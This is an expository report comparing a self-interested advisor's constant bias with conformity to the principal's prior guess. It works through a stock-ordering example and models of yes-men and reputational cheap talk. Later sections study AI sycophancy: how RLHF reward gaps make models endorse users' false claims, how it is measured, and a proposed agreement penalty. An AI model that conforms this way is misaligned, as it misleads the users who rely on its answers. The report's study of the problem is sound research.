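# When an Advisor's Conformity to the Principal Is Worse Than the Advisor's Original Bias

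## Biased advice and conforming advice

A decision-maker, whom economists call the principal, often relies on an advisor who knows more. Economists have long studied advisors who want something different from the principal and slant their advice to get it. One remedy is to reward advice that the principal approves of. This may well reduce the slant, but it also gives the advisor a reason to tell the principal what she already believes, and the advice can end up worse. AI systems have made this a practical problem through sycophancy, their tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief beyond what the evidence warrants. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace part of this tendency to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, because those judgments can favour agreement over correctness.

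Suppose the head of a firm has to order stock for the season, and the best order is θ (theta) thousand units. She does not know θ, but her purchasing advisor does. He gains from large orders, perhaps because a supplier pays him commission, so he reports θ + 2. When the firm needs 14 thousand units, he tells her 16 thousand. After a few seasons of leftover stock, she starts to reward advice she likes with praise and with a bonus that depends on her opinion of him. She has also let it be known that her own guess is 10 thousand. His reports lose their upward bias but drift toward 10 thousand. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that ordinary incentives are enough to produce this drift. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* retells the model, a boss who can check the work only against her own rough estimate has to pay for closeness to that estimate.

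### The quantities in the example

The head is the principal, the person or body that makes the decision and judges the advisor. The advisor is the better-informed expert who reports to her, and could also be software. The state, θ, is the fact that determines the best decision, which the advisor observes but the principal does not. The principal's prior guess, m, is her best estimate of the state before she hears the advice. In this example, m is 10.

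Suppose that the principal's guess is right on average and that the best order varies around it with a standard deviation of σ = 5 (in thousands, like every quantity in the example). If the variation follows a bell curve, θ falls between 5 and 15 in about two seasons out of three. The residual variance, σ² = 25, is how much the state still varies given everything the principal knows.

The bias, b, is the constant amount by which a self-interested advisor pushes the report away from the state, so b = 2. The conformity weight, λ (lambda), is the share of the distance from the state to the prior guess that the report travels. At λ = 0 there is no pull at all, and at λ = 1 the advisor simply repeats the head's guess back to her. The two kinds of report are then:

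- biased report = θ + b
- conforming report = (1 − λ)θ + λm

The second formula contains no b because it describes the case where approval has removed the bias completely, which is about the best the head could hope for from her bonus.

Mild conformity is easy to miss. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) describes an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fail, while his boss is convinced that it will close. If the employee tells his boss that it may not work out but there is still hope, he moves partway toward his boss's view without endorsing it. The paper's pander score measures this movement in AI models. It is the slope of the belief expressed in a model's answer on the belief expressed in the user's prompt, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the answers move, on average, about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. This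 is similar to λ = 0.2, but the two numbers are not interchangeable because the score works on log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p) and λ works on the quantity itself.

### Why the loss is squared

Decision loss is the squared distance between the decision and the state, and lower is better. For example, ordering 16 when 14 was best gives a loss of 2² = 4.

Squared loss is partly a matter of convention. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model that most of this literature builds on. In it, a better-informed sender advises a receiver, whose action affects them both. In the usual version, which *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) sets out, the receiver's payoff from an action a is −(a − θ)² and the sender's is −(a − (θ + b))². The sender's favourite action is therefore always a distance b from the receiver's, which is why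 the bias in the example is constant.

A better reason than convention for squaring the error is that smooth functions look quadratic near their minimum, a general point made in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. Whatever a wrong order costs the firm, the cost is lowest at θ, and if it changes smoothly, it must be nearly flat there. A small error then costs very little, and doubling it roughly quadruples the cost. Squares also make averages easy to work with, because the average squared error equals the variance of the error plus the square of its mean.

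Real stock costs are less regular than this approximation. Unsold coats can go into a sale, while an empty shelf may lose a customer for good, so an order that is 2 too high need not cost as much as an order that is 2 too low. The approximation is also least accurate for large errors, which will matter because conformity produces some very large ones.

### How the two errors differ

Suppose the conforming advisor reports the midpoint between the truth and the head's guess (λ = 0.5), and the head orders whatever he reports. Her guess stays at 10 while the best order changes from season to season.

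| Best order (θ) | Biased report | Loss | Conforming report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 14 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 22 | 4 | 15 | 25 |

The biased advisor gives the head a loss of 4 every time. The conforming advisor causes no loss when the head's initial estimate is right, but the loss grows with her error. The conforming report misses the state by λ(m − θ), so the loss is λ²(θ − m)², and doubling the head's error quadruples it. In the season when θ was 10, the conforming advisor's report was exactly right, but the head would have ordered 10 without an advisor.

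The errors also differ in direction. The biased report is always too high, while the conforming report is too high when demand is weak and too low when demand is strong, so its errors cancel out over many seasons. A head who checked only whether her advisor's figures ran high or low on average would find fault with the biased advisor but not the conforming one.

Misses that cancel out on average still cost money, because she pays for each wrong order. Averaged over all seasons, the midpoint report has a loss of 0.5² × 25 = 6.25, against 4 for the biased report. In general, conformity is worse than bias when λ² times the average squared gap between θ and m exceeds b². This comparison depends partly on using squared loss. If the firm's costs rose in proportion to the size of the miss instead, the two advisors would do about equally well, because under a bell curve the midpoint report misses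 by about 2 on average, the same as the bias. Squaring counts a single miss of 10 as heavily as a hundred misses of 1, so it penalizes an advisor who is usually close but occasionally far off. Whether that is fair depends on the business, but a firm that one terrible season could bankrupt should probably give large errors more weight.

### Conformity and warranted deference

Moving toward the principal's opinion sometimes improves the advice. For example, the head may have heard that a competitor is about to close, which the advisor's sales data do not show. Her guess then carries information about θ that the advisor lacks.

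Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined normative influence as an influence to conform to another person's positive expectations, and informational influence as an influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. Deutsch and Gerard partly separated them by holding the information fixed. Students judged the lengths of lines after seeing what they took to be the answers of three others, and on 24 of the 36 trials those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Everyone in the comparison sat behind a partition and answered by pressing a button. The experimenters told some of them that they belonged to a group competing for theatre tickets, which would go to the five groups with the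 fewest errors. These students followed the wrong answers 12.5 times on average, and the others 5.9 times. Both sets saw the same evidence, and the prize was for accuracy, so the extra errors seem to come from social pressure. The samples were tiny (15 and 13 people) and the pressure came from peers, not from a boss, but the experiment does show that other people's opinions can have twice the influence without being any better as evidence.

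How much deference is warranted has an exact answer in simple cases. Suppose, for a moment, that the advisor does not know θ but has an estimate of it, with an error whose standard deviation is τ (tau). The head's guess rests on separate information and has a standard deviation of 5. If both errors follow bell curves, the best combined estimate puts this weight on her guess:

warranted weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

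With τ = 2, the weight on the head's opinion is 4/29, or about 14%. An advisor whose own estimate is 20, and who hears that the head thinks 10, should therefore come down to about 18.6. If he reports 15 instead, he has moved by 5 when the evidence justified only 1.4, and the other 3.6 is conformity. Whether a report of 15 is conformity depends on how precise his own estimate is. If it had been as rough as hers, with τ = 5, the warranted weight would have been one half and 15 would have been exactly right.

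The calculation also depends on her guess containing information he lacks. If she based it on his briefing from last month, he learns nothing new from it and has no reason to move toward it. Economists who write about yes-men allow for this. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins describe yes-men as employees whose investment decisions agree "excessively" with a supervisor's preconceived notions.

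Researchers on AI sycophancy face the same difficulty, because a model that changes its answer after hearing the user's view may only be doing what a sensible advisor would do. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore counts a shift toward the user's cue as sycophancy only if it also involves a loss of epistemic integrity, and allows that a shift in light of new evidence may be appropriate. Botas and colleagues try to exclude such evidence from their prompts. They choose questions on which a user is very unlikely to know anything the model does not, and discard any prompt in which either of two AI judges finds new evidence. This should bring the warranted weight on the user's view to about zero, so they count any remaining shift as deference.

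In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) leave the opinion in the prompt and subtract its value as evidence. They ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party predicting the outcome, and with the user making the same prediction. They measure sycophancy as the change in the model's answer between the second and third versions. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the total shift averaged 0.40 in log-odds, enough to move an estimate of 50% to about 60%, but the third party's opinion alone produced 0.32 of it. For a small Llama model from Meta, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, and practically the whole shift of 0.55 appeared only when the user made the prediction. The two models would have looked fairly similar in a test that compared only the first and third answers. The subtraction is imperfect because a third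 party's unsupported prediction may itself move a model further than it should, and Atwell and colleagues expected some of the sycophancy to show up there already.

Luck can also hide conformity. Suppose the advisor's evidence points to 20, he says 10 to please the head, and demand happens to come in at 10. The advice was bad even though the order turned out to be exactly right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on how the answer turned out. In Atwell and colleagues' data, some models moved too little when they received evidence, and the pull of the user's opinion often brought their answers closer to the correct probability by accident.

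Shapira and colleagues also doubt that the models conform because they want approval. In their experiments, a user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader was going to see them. That would not change the arithmetic of λ, since the loss depends on how far the report moves and not on the motive. Reducing conformity is more complicated, however, because models that deferred less to users also tended to defer less to sources described as reliable. A low measured λ may therefore belong to an advisor that disregards everyone, including reliable sources.

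### What the baseline assumes

Two assumptions simplify the basic comparison, which the report relaxes later. The first is that the advisor knows the state exactly. Then τ and the warranted weight are both zero, so every step toward m is conformity and none of it is a justified response to evidence. This assumption fits the purchasing advisor with a full order book in front of him better than a forecaster.

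The second is that the principal orders whatever number the advisor reports. Her alternatives may be worse. If she ignored him and ordered 10 every season, her average loss would be 25, and following him reduces it to 4. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better by delegating the decision to a better-informed agent than by communicating with him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Always following the agent's report is equivalent to delegating the decision. Deimen and Szalay describe an equilibrium in which one division of a firm takes another's advice at face value, so the informed division gets the decision it wants regardless of which one has formal authority.

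A head who knows about the commission could subtract 2 from the advisor's figure. In some models she effectively does. In *Private Languages* (2026), the sender has a constant bias, and its size does not affect the receiver's welfare because the receiver undoes it in equilibrium. Correction does not always work this well, since an advisor who expects it can change how he reports. In the model of Sobel and Crawford, he reveals only the range in which the state lies, so the head no longer gets an exact figure to correct.

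## What rewarding approval removes from advice and what it adds

A bonus that depends on the head's opinion gives the purchasing advisor two aims at once. Because of the commission he still wants her to order θ + b, but he also wants to stay close to her guess, m. Suppose he picks the report r that makes this sum as small as possible:

(1 − λ)(r − θ − b)² + λ(r − m)²

His best report is (1 − λ)(θ + b) + λm. With θ = 14, b = 2, m = 10 and λ = 0.5, he reports 13. The bonus halves his bias from 2 to 1, but it also pulls the report 2 toward her guess. This is partial replacement, in which approval reduces the bias only as fast as it adds conformity, and the bias disappears only when he repeats her guess. The conforming report in the earlier table had no bias at λ = 0.5. Such full replacement requires approval to end the conflict of interest itself, for example because he gives up the commission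 for fear that she will hear of it.

This algebra takes the pull as given. Economic models of advice try to explain where it comes from, and they disagree about its direction.

### Paying for agreement when nobody can check the answer

In Prendergast's model, the worker's incentive to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate effort. If the firm never learns what the best order would have been, the head can only base the worker's pay on how close the worker's estimate is to her own. This assumption is realistic enough, since a shop that sells out of coats doesn't find out how many more it could have sold.

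A bonus for closeness to her estimate rewards the advisor for careful work, even though nobody compares his figure with actual demand. The error in her estimate has a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the error in his is independent of hers and has a standard deviation of 5 if he glances at the sales data and 2 if he studies them. If he reports what he finds, the average squared distance between their figures is 25 + 25 = 50 when he glances and 25 + 4 = 29 when he studies. The bonus shrinks as this distance grows, so he earns more on average by studying the data.

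The trouble starts when he can find out what she thinks. Suppose he hears office gossip about her estimate, and the gossip is off by about 5. To get as close as possible to her estimate, he should give the gossip a weight of 29/54, or 54%. As evidence about demand, it should get only 4/54, or 7%. If his data point to 20 and the gossip to 10, he reports 14.6, when the best estimate of demand is 19.3. He also has less reason to work, because studying the data now cuts the expected squared distance between his report and her estimate only from 16.7 to 13.4. If she simply tells him her estimate, he can repeat it and collect the whole bonus without opening the sales data.

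Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. This inefficiency arises even when workers do not mind risk, although economists often explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of it. Firms in the model are also more likely to centralize decisions, presumably because a report that echoes the manager does little to improve on the decision she would make alone.

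Rewarding employees for agreeing with one another does not solve the problem. Overcoming Bias points out that a boss with several employees could pay each according to how close their estimate is to the others', but they would then have a reason to study their colleagues instead of the question. Competition for rank can make things worse. Nyman and Cummins find that when employees compete this way, the threat of yes-man behaviour may push their effort to gather information down to zero or above the efficient level.

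The theory implies that a boss in this position should keep her estimate to herself, yet many real bosses make their views plain. Overcoming Bias suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who take disagreement between a manager and her staff as a sign that the manager is incompetent, so she gains by making sure her staff know what to say. This is speculation, but it would explain why conformity survives in firms where bosses could easily hide their opinions.

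Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that what they call integrity contracts can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully, so the firm does as well as if it could observe everything he did and knew.

A simplified scheme shows how that could work. The head asks the advisor for two numbers, his estimate of demand and his prediction of her estimate, and pays him only for the accuracy of the prediction. He still has a reason to study the sales data, because her estimate tends to follow demand and the data therefore help him predict her estimate. His pay doesn't depend on his own estimate, so he loses nothing by reporting it honestly. In the example with gossip, he would predict 14.6 as her estimate and report 20 as his own.

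Such a scheme requires the head to commit to the formula in advance and record her own estimate truthfully, even when a false entry would save her the bonus. She also has to keep her approval of the demand figure out of the advisor's pay, his promotion and her manner toward him. He is honest only because he is indifferent, so even a slight wish to please her would bring the conformity back. The scheme would not restrain an advisor with a commission, who could predict her estimate accurately, collect his bonus and still report θ + 2 as demand. It resolves a conflict between effort and honesty, not the bias that led her to reward approval.

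### Honest advisors who fear looking biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an advisor may distort his advice even if he has no pay at stake and wants exactly what the principal wants. Its example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker may take her for a racist and discount her other advice, so she recommends affirmative action even though she thinks it will fail.

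In Morris's game the state is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The advisor receives a signal that is right more than half the time but not always. He may be honest and share the principal's preferences, or be biased and always want her to take the highest possible action. She does not know which he is when she hears his message and acts. Her loss is again the squared difference between her action and the state, so her best action is the probability she gives to state 1. The state then becomes public, she revises her opinion of the advisor, and the two play once more with a new state.

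The model is solved backward from the later decision, after which reputation no longer matters. At that point, the honest advisor reports his signal and the biased one always says 1. Suppose signals are right three times out of four. If the principal hears 0, she knows that the advisor is honest and chooses 0.25. If she hears 1, her choice depends on his reputation. She chooses about 0.58 if she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is honest, and about 0.70 if she thinks the chance is 90%. A better reputation gives the advisor more influence over her choice, and in this model that is the only reason either kind of advisor cares about it.

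In the earlier round, the biased advisor must say 1 more often than the honest one. Otherwise, saying 1 would not hurt his reputation, and he would say it every time. Saying 1 therefore always lowers an advisor's reputation, even when 1 proves correct. Suppose an advisor has a 50% reputation and biased advisors always say 1, as they do when they care equally about the two decisions. If this advisor says 1 and is right, his reputation falls to 43%. If he says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 20%. If he says 0, it rises to 100% whatever happens.

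Morris distinguishes three effects on the principal. The discipline effect is that a biased advisor sometimes tells the truth to protect his reputation. He does this mostly when his reputation is middling, because a single report won't change a very good or very bad one by much. The sorting effect is that the principal learns something about the advisor's type, which helps her later. The political correctness effect is that an honest advisor who sees signal 1 may report 0. Discipline and sorting help the principal, but political correctness hurts her, and any of the three can dominate.

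In the numerical example, the honest advisor's incentive to lie outweighs his incentive to improve the current decision only once the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the current one. Beyond that point, the distortion reinforces itself. The more often honest advisors say 0 regardless of their signals, the less the principal reacts to hearing 0, so a false 0 does less harm and becomes more tempting. The biased advisor also stops saying 1, because it ruins his reputation and the principal no longer believes it. If the later decision is important enough, the messages carry no information, and the discipline and sorting effects disappear.

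This is somewhat reassuring, as Morris notes, because information is certain to disappear only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. But the reassurance depends on why the advisor wants a good reputation. If he wants it to be promoted or rehired, he may have a large stake in looking honest even when the current decision matters greatly to the principal. The analysis of the earlier round is the same in that case.

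An honest advisor who fears looking biased shifts his report away from the suspected bias, which is not necessarily toward the principal's prior guess. Suppose the head suspects her advisor of taking a commission on large orders, but he is honest. If the best order is 14 and her guess is 10, he might report 12 to look unbiased, and an observer could easily mistake this for conformity. If the best order is 6, the same fear would lead him to report 5 or 4, which is further from her guess than the truth, whereas a conforming advisor would have reported 8. In the earlier formulas, the fear of looking biased works like a negative b, and λ does not capture it.

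The result depends on assumptions that matter for the comparison. If the advisor knows the state exactly and cares enough about the future, he can tell the truth in equilibrium, because the principal can treat any wrong message as proof of bias. The problem is therefore more serious for forecasters than for the advisor with a full order book. The result also depends on the principal suspecting bias in one known direction. If she thinks he might be biased either way and there are many possible messages, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle, which would look much more like conformity from outside. Finally, the principal in Morris's model discounts what she hears, so her decisions are right on average and suffer only from missing information. A head who orders whatever her advisor says does no discounting, so her decisions can also be wrong on average.

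### Experts who want to look accurate

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert whom nobody suspects of bias. He has no stake in the decision and only wants people to think he is well informed. The evaluator, who acts as the principal, hears his report, later sees the true state and revises her opinion of his ability. Despite this check, the expert usually does not report honestly.

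The simplest case has two states, say strong and weak demand. If an average expert's signal is right 75% of the time, he reports it truthfully as long as the initial probability of strong demand is between 25% and 75%. If that probability is 80%, an expert whose signal indicates weak demand still thinks strong demand is 57% likely, so he is more likely to look accurate if he says strong. He would say strong whatever his signal, so his report contains no information.

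Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals can take any value in a range, complete honesty is impossible except in special cases. In a setting much like the stock example, where the state varies symmetrically around an expected value and good experts' signals fall closer to the truth, the expert wants to shade his report toward the expected value. He fears that the evaluator will attribute an extreme report to a noisy signal and conclude that he is a poor expert.

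In a version with normal distributions, the expert's best deviation from truthful reporting is to present his best estimate as his raw signal. An expert who sees 20 therefore reports 18.6, as in the earlier example of warranted deference. Whether this does harm depends on how the head interprets the number. Her order matches his best estimate if she orders the amount he reports. If she thinks the number is his raw signal, she adjusts for noise a second time and orders 17.4. Advice that seems timid may therefore be sound advice that she has misread.

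A rational evaluator will expect the shading, so fine distinctions in the expert's report become useless. In the bell-curve case, there is always an equilibrium in which the expert says only whether his signal is above or below the expected value. Using the numbers from the same example and treating the size of the expert's error as known, the head's average loss would then be about 11.3, compared with 3.4 if the expert could credibly report his exact signal and 25 if he said nothing. As with the conforming advisor, the errors cancel out on average.

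In this model, both parties share the same expected value. In Prendergast's model, the worker aims at the manager's private estimate because the manager will never see the truth. When the manager will judge an expert against the truth, the expert has much less reason to adopt a guess that only the manager holds. The report moves in the same direction under both models if the head's 10 is what everyone in the trade expects, but it can move in different directions if the 10 is her personal hunch.

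Experts are not always conservative either. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when experts know their own ability, the more able ones shade their reports less, as long as the evaluator expects them to report their signals. If she expects their overall opinions, they exaggerate, because strong opinions suggest ability. Adding rival experts changes nothing when each has independent information and cares about his own reputation in the usual way. In a winner-take-all contest, they may prefer to differ from one another. If the firm could verify the report, it could restore honesty by paying experts an amount that exactly offsets the temptation to shade. This could cost less if the payment also depended on the state. A firm that learns the state can use such payments, whereas Prendergast's firm never learns it.

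### Whether approval makes advisors work

The advisor's information has mostly been fixed so far, but when he has to gather it himself, a wish to impress can do good. *On the bad reputation of reputational concerns* (Visser, Swank and Suurmond, 2004) studies an agent who can exert effort to learn whether a project is worthwhile. Effort makes only a smart agent better informed. If the agent does not know whether he is smart or dumb, his concern for his reputation benefits society. If he does know, it may still benefit society, because the smart agent works harder to avoid being taken for a dumb one. However, the dumb agent makes unconventional and inefficient decisions to pass for smart. This distortion is the opposite of conformity, since an unusual decision looks clever here.

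Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find that a difference of opinion can motivate an adviser to look for evidence, a motive that rewarding approval may destroy. Their adviser wants the same thing as the decision maker but holds a different prior opinion about the state, and both know it. He can work to find evidence, which he can withhold but not fake.

Disagreement makes the search more attractive to the adviser. Suppose the head expects demand to average 10 and the adviser expects 15, each with a standard deviation of 5, and a good market study would have an error of 2. If he had to disclose whatever he found, an adviser who agreed with her would expect the study to reduce the average loss by about 22. The adviser who expects 15 thinks she will order far too little and that the evidence will show it, so he expects the same study to reduce the loss by about 46. Che and Kartik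 call this the persuasion motive. He also has a defensive reason to search. She knows he would suppress evidence against his opinion, so when he reports nothing, she assumes he found such evidence and moves her decision away from his view. Showing her evidence avoids this penalty, which they call prejudice.

She is right to be suspicious. Suppose the study points to 9, and the adviser, combining this with his own opinion, thinks the best order is 9.8. She will order 9.1 if he shows her the study, but might stay at 10 if he doesn't. Since 10 is closer to what he wants, he says nothing. A like-minded adviser would have shown her the study, but he would have been less keen to commission it.

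When the decision maker can choose her adviser, Che and Kartik find that she should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. If the disagreement is very small, she loses far less from the information he withholds than she gains from the extra effort he makes to persuade her. Letting him make the decision would remove this advantage, because he would no longer have anyone to persuade.

Whether approval raises effort therefore depends on what the principal approves of. If she rewards signs of being well informed, advisors have a reason to study. If she rewards agreement, or gradually replaces dissenters with people who think as she does, she gets franker reports from people who have investigated less. A small conflict of interest lacks the benefit of a small difference of opinion. The advisor with a commission has no reason to expect the sales data to favour large orders, so he lacks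 the persuasion motive. Che and Kartik find that a slight difference in preferences alone need not benefit the decision maker. The head can therefore object to a commission and still have reason to keep advisors who disagree with her.

### Training AI models on approval

RLHF rewards approval much as the head's bonus does, except that the approval usually comes from people who compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a separate model, called a reward model, to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers while limiting how far it moves from the original, or base, model.

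In their analysis of this process, Shapira and colleagues start from an idealized result. After training, the probability of each answer y is its base probability multiplied by e^(βr(y)) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r(y) is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers optimize. Now let g be any measure of behaviour, for instance 1 when an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 when it does not. The new average of g is the base model's average of g·e^(βr) divided by Z, the base model's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the old average of g leaves

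change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is also taken over the base model's answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when the answers that endorse false claims tend to be those to which training gives extra weight.

For example, suppose the base model endorses a false claim 20% of the time. If e^(βr) averages 1.5 among the endorsing answers and 1 among the correcting ones, the trained model endorses the claim 0.3/1.1 = 27% of the time. If the base model were already confident of the right answer and endorsed the claim only 1% of the time, the same weights would raise the rate to just 1.5%.

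Occasionally endorsing the user's claim outright also produces a larger average loss than always conceding a little, even when both shift the advice by the same amount on average. If the claim is a number, an advisor who repeats the user's figure 27% of the time and is otherwise accurate has an average loss of 0.27(θ − m)². One who always moves 27% of the way from the accurate answer to the user's figure has a loss of only 0.07(θ − m)².

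When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so sycophancy rises if endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in averages the mean reward gap. The rule can fail under strong optimization because the highest scores come to dominate. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while a tenth of correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Endorsing answers have the higher mean, and training favours them at β = 0.5. At β = 2, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else, and training favours correction. High-scoring endorsements could cause the opposite reversal.

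The gap comes only from how the people judging the answers choose between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model can reproduce their preferences exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that the endorsing answer wins such a comparison. This average can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1%. Endorsing answers then win 54% of the time overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would reduce endorsement.

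Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when the rater also wrote the question, and so is most likely to share the misconception. Such a rater is much like Prendergast's manager, who has only her own estimate to grade against. When software can check the answer, as unit tests do for code, a correctly built reward need not favour agreement.

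To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as a guess that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer by asking whether the model was sure.

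They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. For each prompt they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, increasing the number of draws to mimic stronger optimization. Sycophancy rose with the number of draws on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

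Rewarding approval improved the answers on most of these prompts and made them worse on a large minority. The percentages count prompts, so they don't measure how much harm each wrong answer would do. They may also overstate the preference for agreement. The researchers produced one set of answers with instructions to support the user and the other with instructions to put accuracy first, so some of the gap may reflect higher scores for an encouraging style. The reward models are also small, and Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger ones.

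Their remedy is an agreement penalty, which they derive but do not test. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. The amount is (1/β) times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of e^(βr), or zero if the ratio is below 1. In the example, with β = 1, this is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which lowers the endorsement rate from 27% to the base model's 20% but no further. Among policies no more sycophantic than the base model, the penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce, so it should preserve as much as possible of what else the training taught.

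To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard to build when an answer supports a view only by leaving things out. They also need to know which of the users' claims are false. They can look up the answer to a trivia question, but they can't look up whether a head's guess about next season's demand is correct, and a penalty on all agreement would punish the model in the seasons when she was right.

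## When conformity costs more than the bias it replaced

The head's bonus is worth paying if it removes more error from the advice than it adds. With a bias of 2 and demand that varies around her guess with a standard deviation of 5, the bonus can make the advice more accurate or less. The thresholds below follow algebraically from the definitions of the two reports, not from a published model. They assume that her guess is right on average and that she orders exactly what the advisor reports. They would change if she were usually too pessimistic or only partly followed his advice.

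### When approval removes the whole bias

Under full replacement, the advisor's only error is the pull toward the head's guess. Its square averages λ²σ² when her guess is right on average, so the two average losses are:

- biased advisor: b²
- conforming advisor: λ²σ²

Conformity is worse than the bias it replaced when λσ is greater than b. The break-even weight is λ = b/σ, which is 2/5 = 0.4 in the example. At λ = 0.3, the head's average loss is 2.25, down from 4 before the bonus, so the bonus has helped her. The midpoint report, at λ = 0.5, is above the break-even weight and raises her average loss to 6.25.

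The less biased the advisor was originally, the less conformity it takes to do harm. The break-even weight falls to 0.2 if his bias is only 1 and rises to 0.8 if it is 4. A head who demands agreement from a nearly honest advisor therefore stands to lose much more than they could gain.

Once b is larger than σ, the principal does better with an advisor who only repeats her own guess than with the biased one. She loses 36 a season with an advisor whose bias is 6 and 25 with one who repeats her guess, but she would also lose only 25 by ignoring him. A principal with more control over the expert can also avoid the larger loss. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the principal can cap the expert's choices, and she never loses more than she would by ignoring the expert, however large the conflict of interest becomes.

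People may still follow a badly biased advisor if they don't realize how biased he is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) models a person who can hand a decision to an AI system but underestimates its bias. Suppose she thinks the bias is half its true size, her own guess has a standard deviation of 5, and studying the question herself would take too much effort. If the true bias is 11, she estimates it at 5.5 and relies on her own guess, which is the right choice. If a better AI system reduces the bias to 9, she estimates it at 4.5 and hands over the decision, and her average squared error rises from 25 to 81. If the AI system had only repeated her own guess, her average squared error would have stayed at 25.

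This mistake seems to be common. He and colleagues asked 300 people in the United States to predict what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose for a human user in ten economic problems. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people choose than to what the model chose. A smaller bias is harmless in itself, so the harm in the example comes from her decision to start following the system. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) proves this for the case where the principal leaves the agent's permitted actions unchanged.

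### When approval only dilutes the bias

Under partial replacement the advisor reports (1 − λ)(θ + b) + λm, and his error is (1 − λ)b + λ(m − θ). The first part is the same every season, and the second averages zero. The average squared error is therefore the square of the first part plus the average square of the second:

average loss = (1 − λ)²b² + λ²σ²

A little conformity now helps. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the bias term by 0.76, from 4 to 3.24, and adds only 0.25 for conformity. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the bias term by 0.60 and adds 1.25. Errors are squared, so a small one adds very little. The first bit of conformity introduces an error that starts from zero, while it reduces a bias that is already large. As λ grows, each further step toward her guess cuts the bias term by less and adds more for conformity.

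The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at

λ = b² / (b² + σ²) = 4/29 ≈ 0.138

where it is 3.45. A quadratic curve is symmetric around its lowest point, so the loss climbs back to the original 4 at exactly twice this weight, λ = 0.276. Beyond that the head would have done better to leave the commission alone. The possible gain is small, since even the ideal amount of pressure cuts her loss by only 14%, while too much pressure can raise it to 25.

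The best weight for her opinion is 4/29, the same weight an honest advisor should give it if his own estimate has a standard error of 2, because a constant error of 2 and a random error of that size have the same average square. The advisor's report combines two imperfect forecasts, his slanted figure and her guess, and forecasters have long known that such a combination can be more accurate than either forecast alone. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the method to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 suggested weighting forecasts in inverse proportion to their past squared errors. With squared errors of 4 for his figure and 25 for her guess, her guess gets a weight of 4/29. The standard derivation, as in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, which his isn't. The answer still holds here because his error is constant and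 hers averages zero, so the two are uncorrelated.

The mixture leaves the head worse off whenever the best order is below 8, which happens in about a third of seasons. Demand is weak in those seasons, and the commission and her guess both push the order up. If the best order is 4, the advisor's report rises from 6 to 6.55 at the ideal weight, and the loss rises from 4 to 6.5. If the best order is 14, his report falls from 16 to 15.2, and the loss falls from 4 to 1.4.

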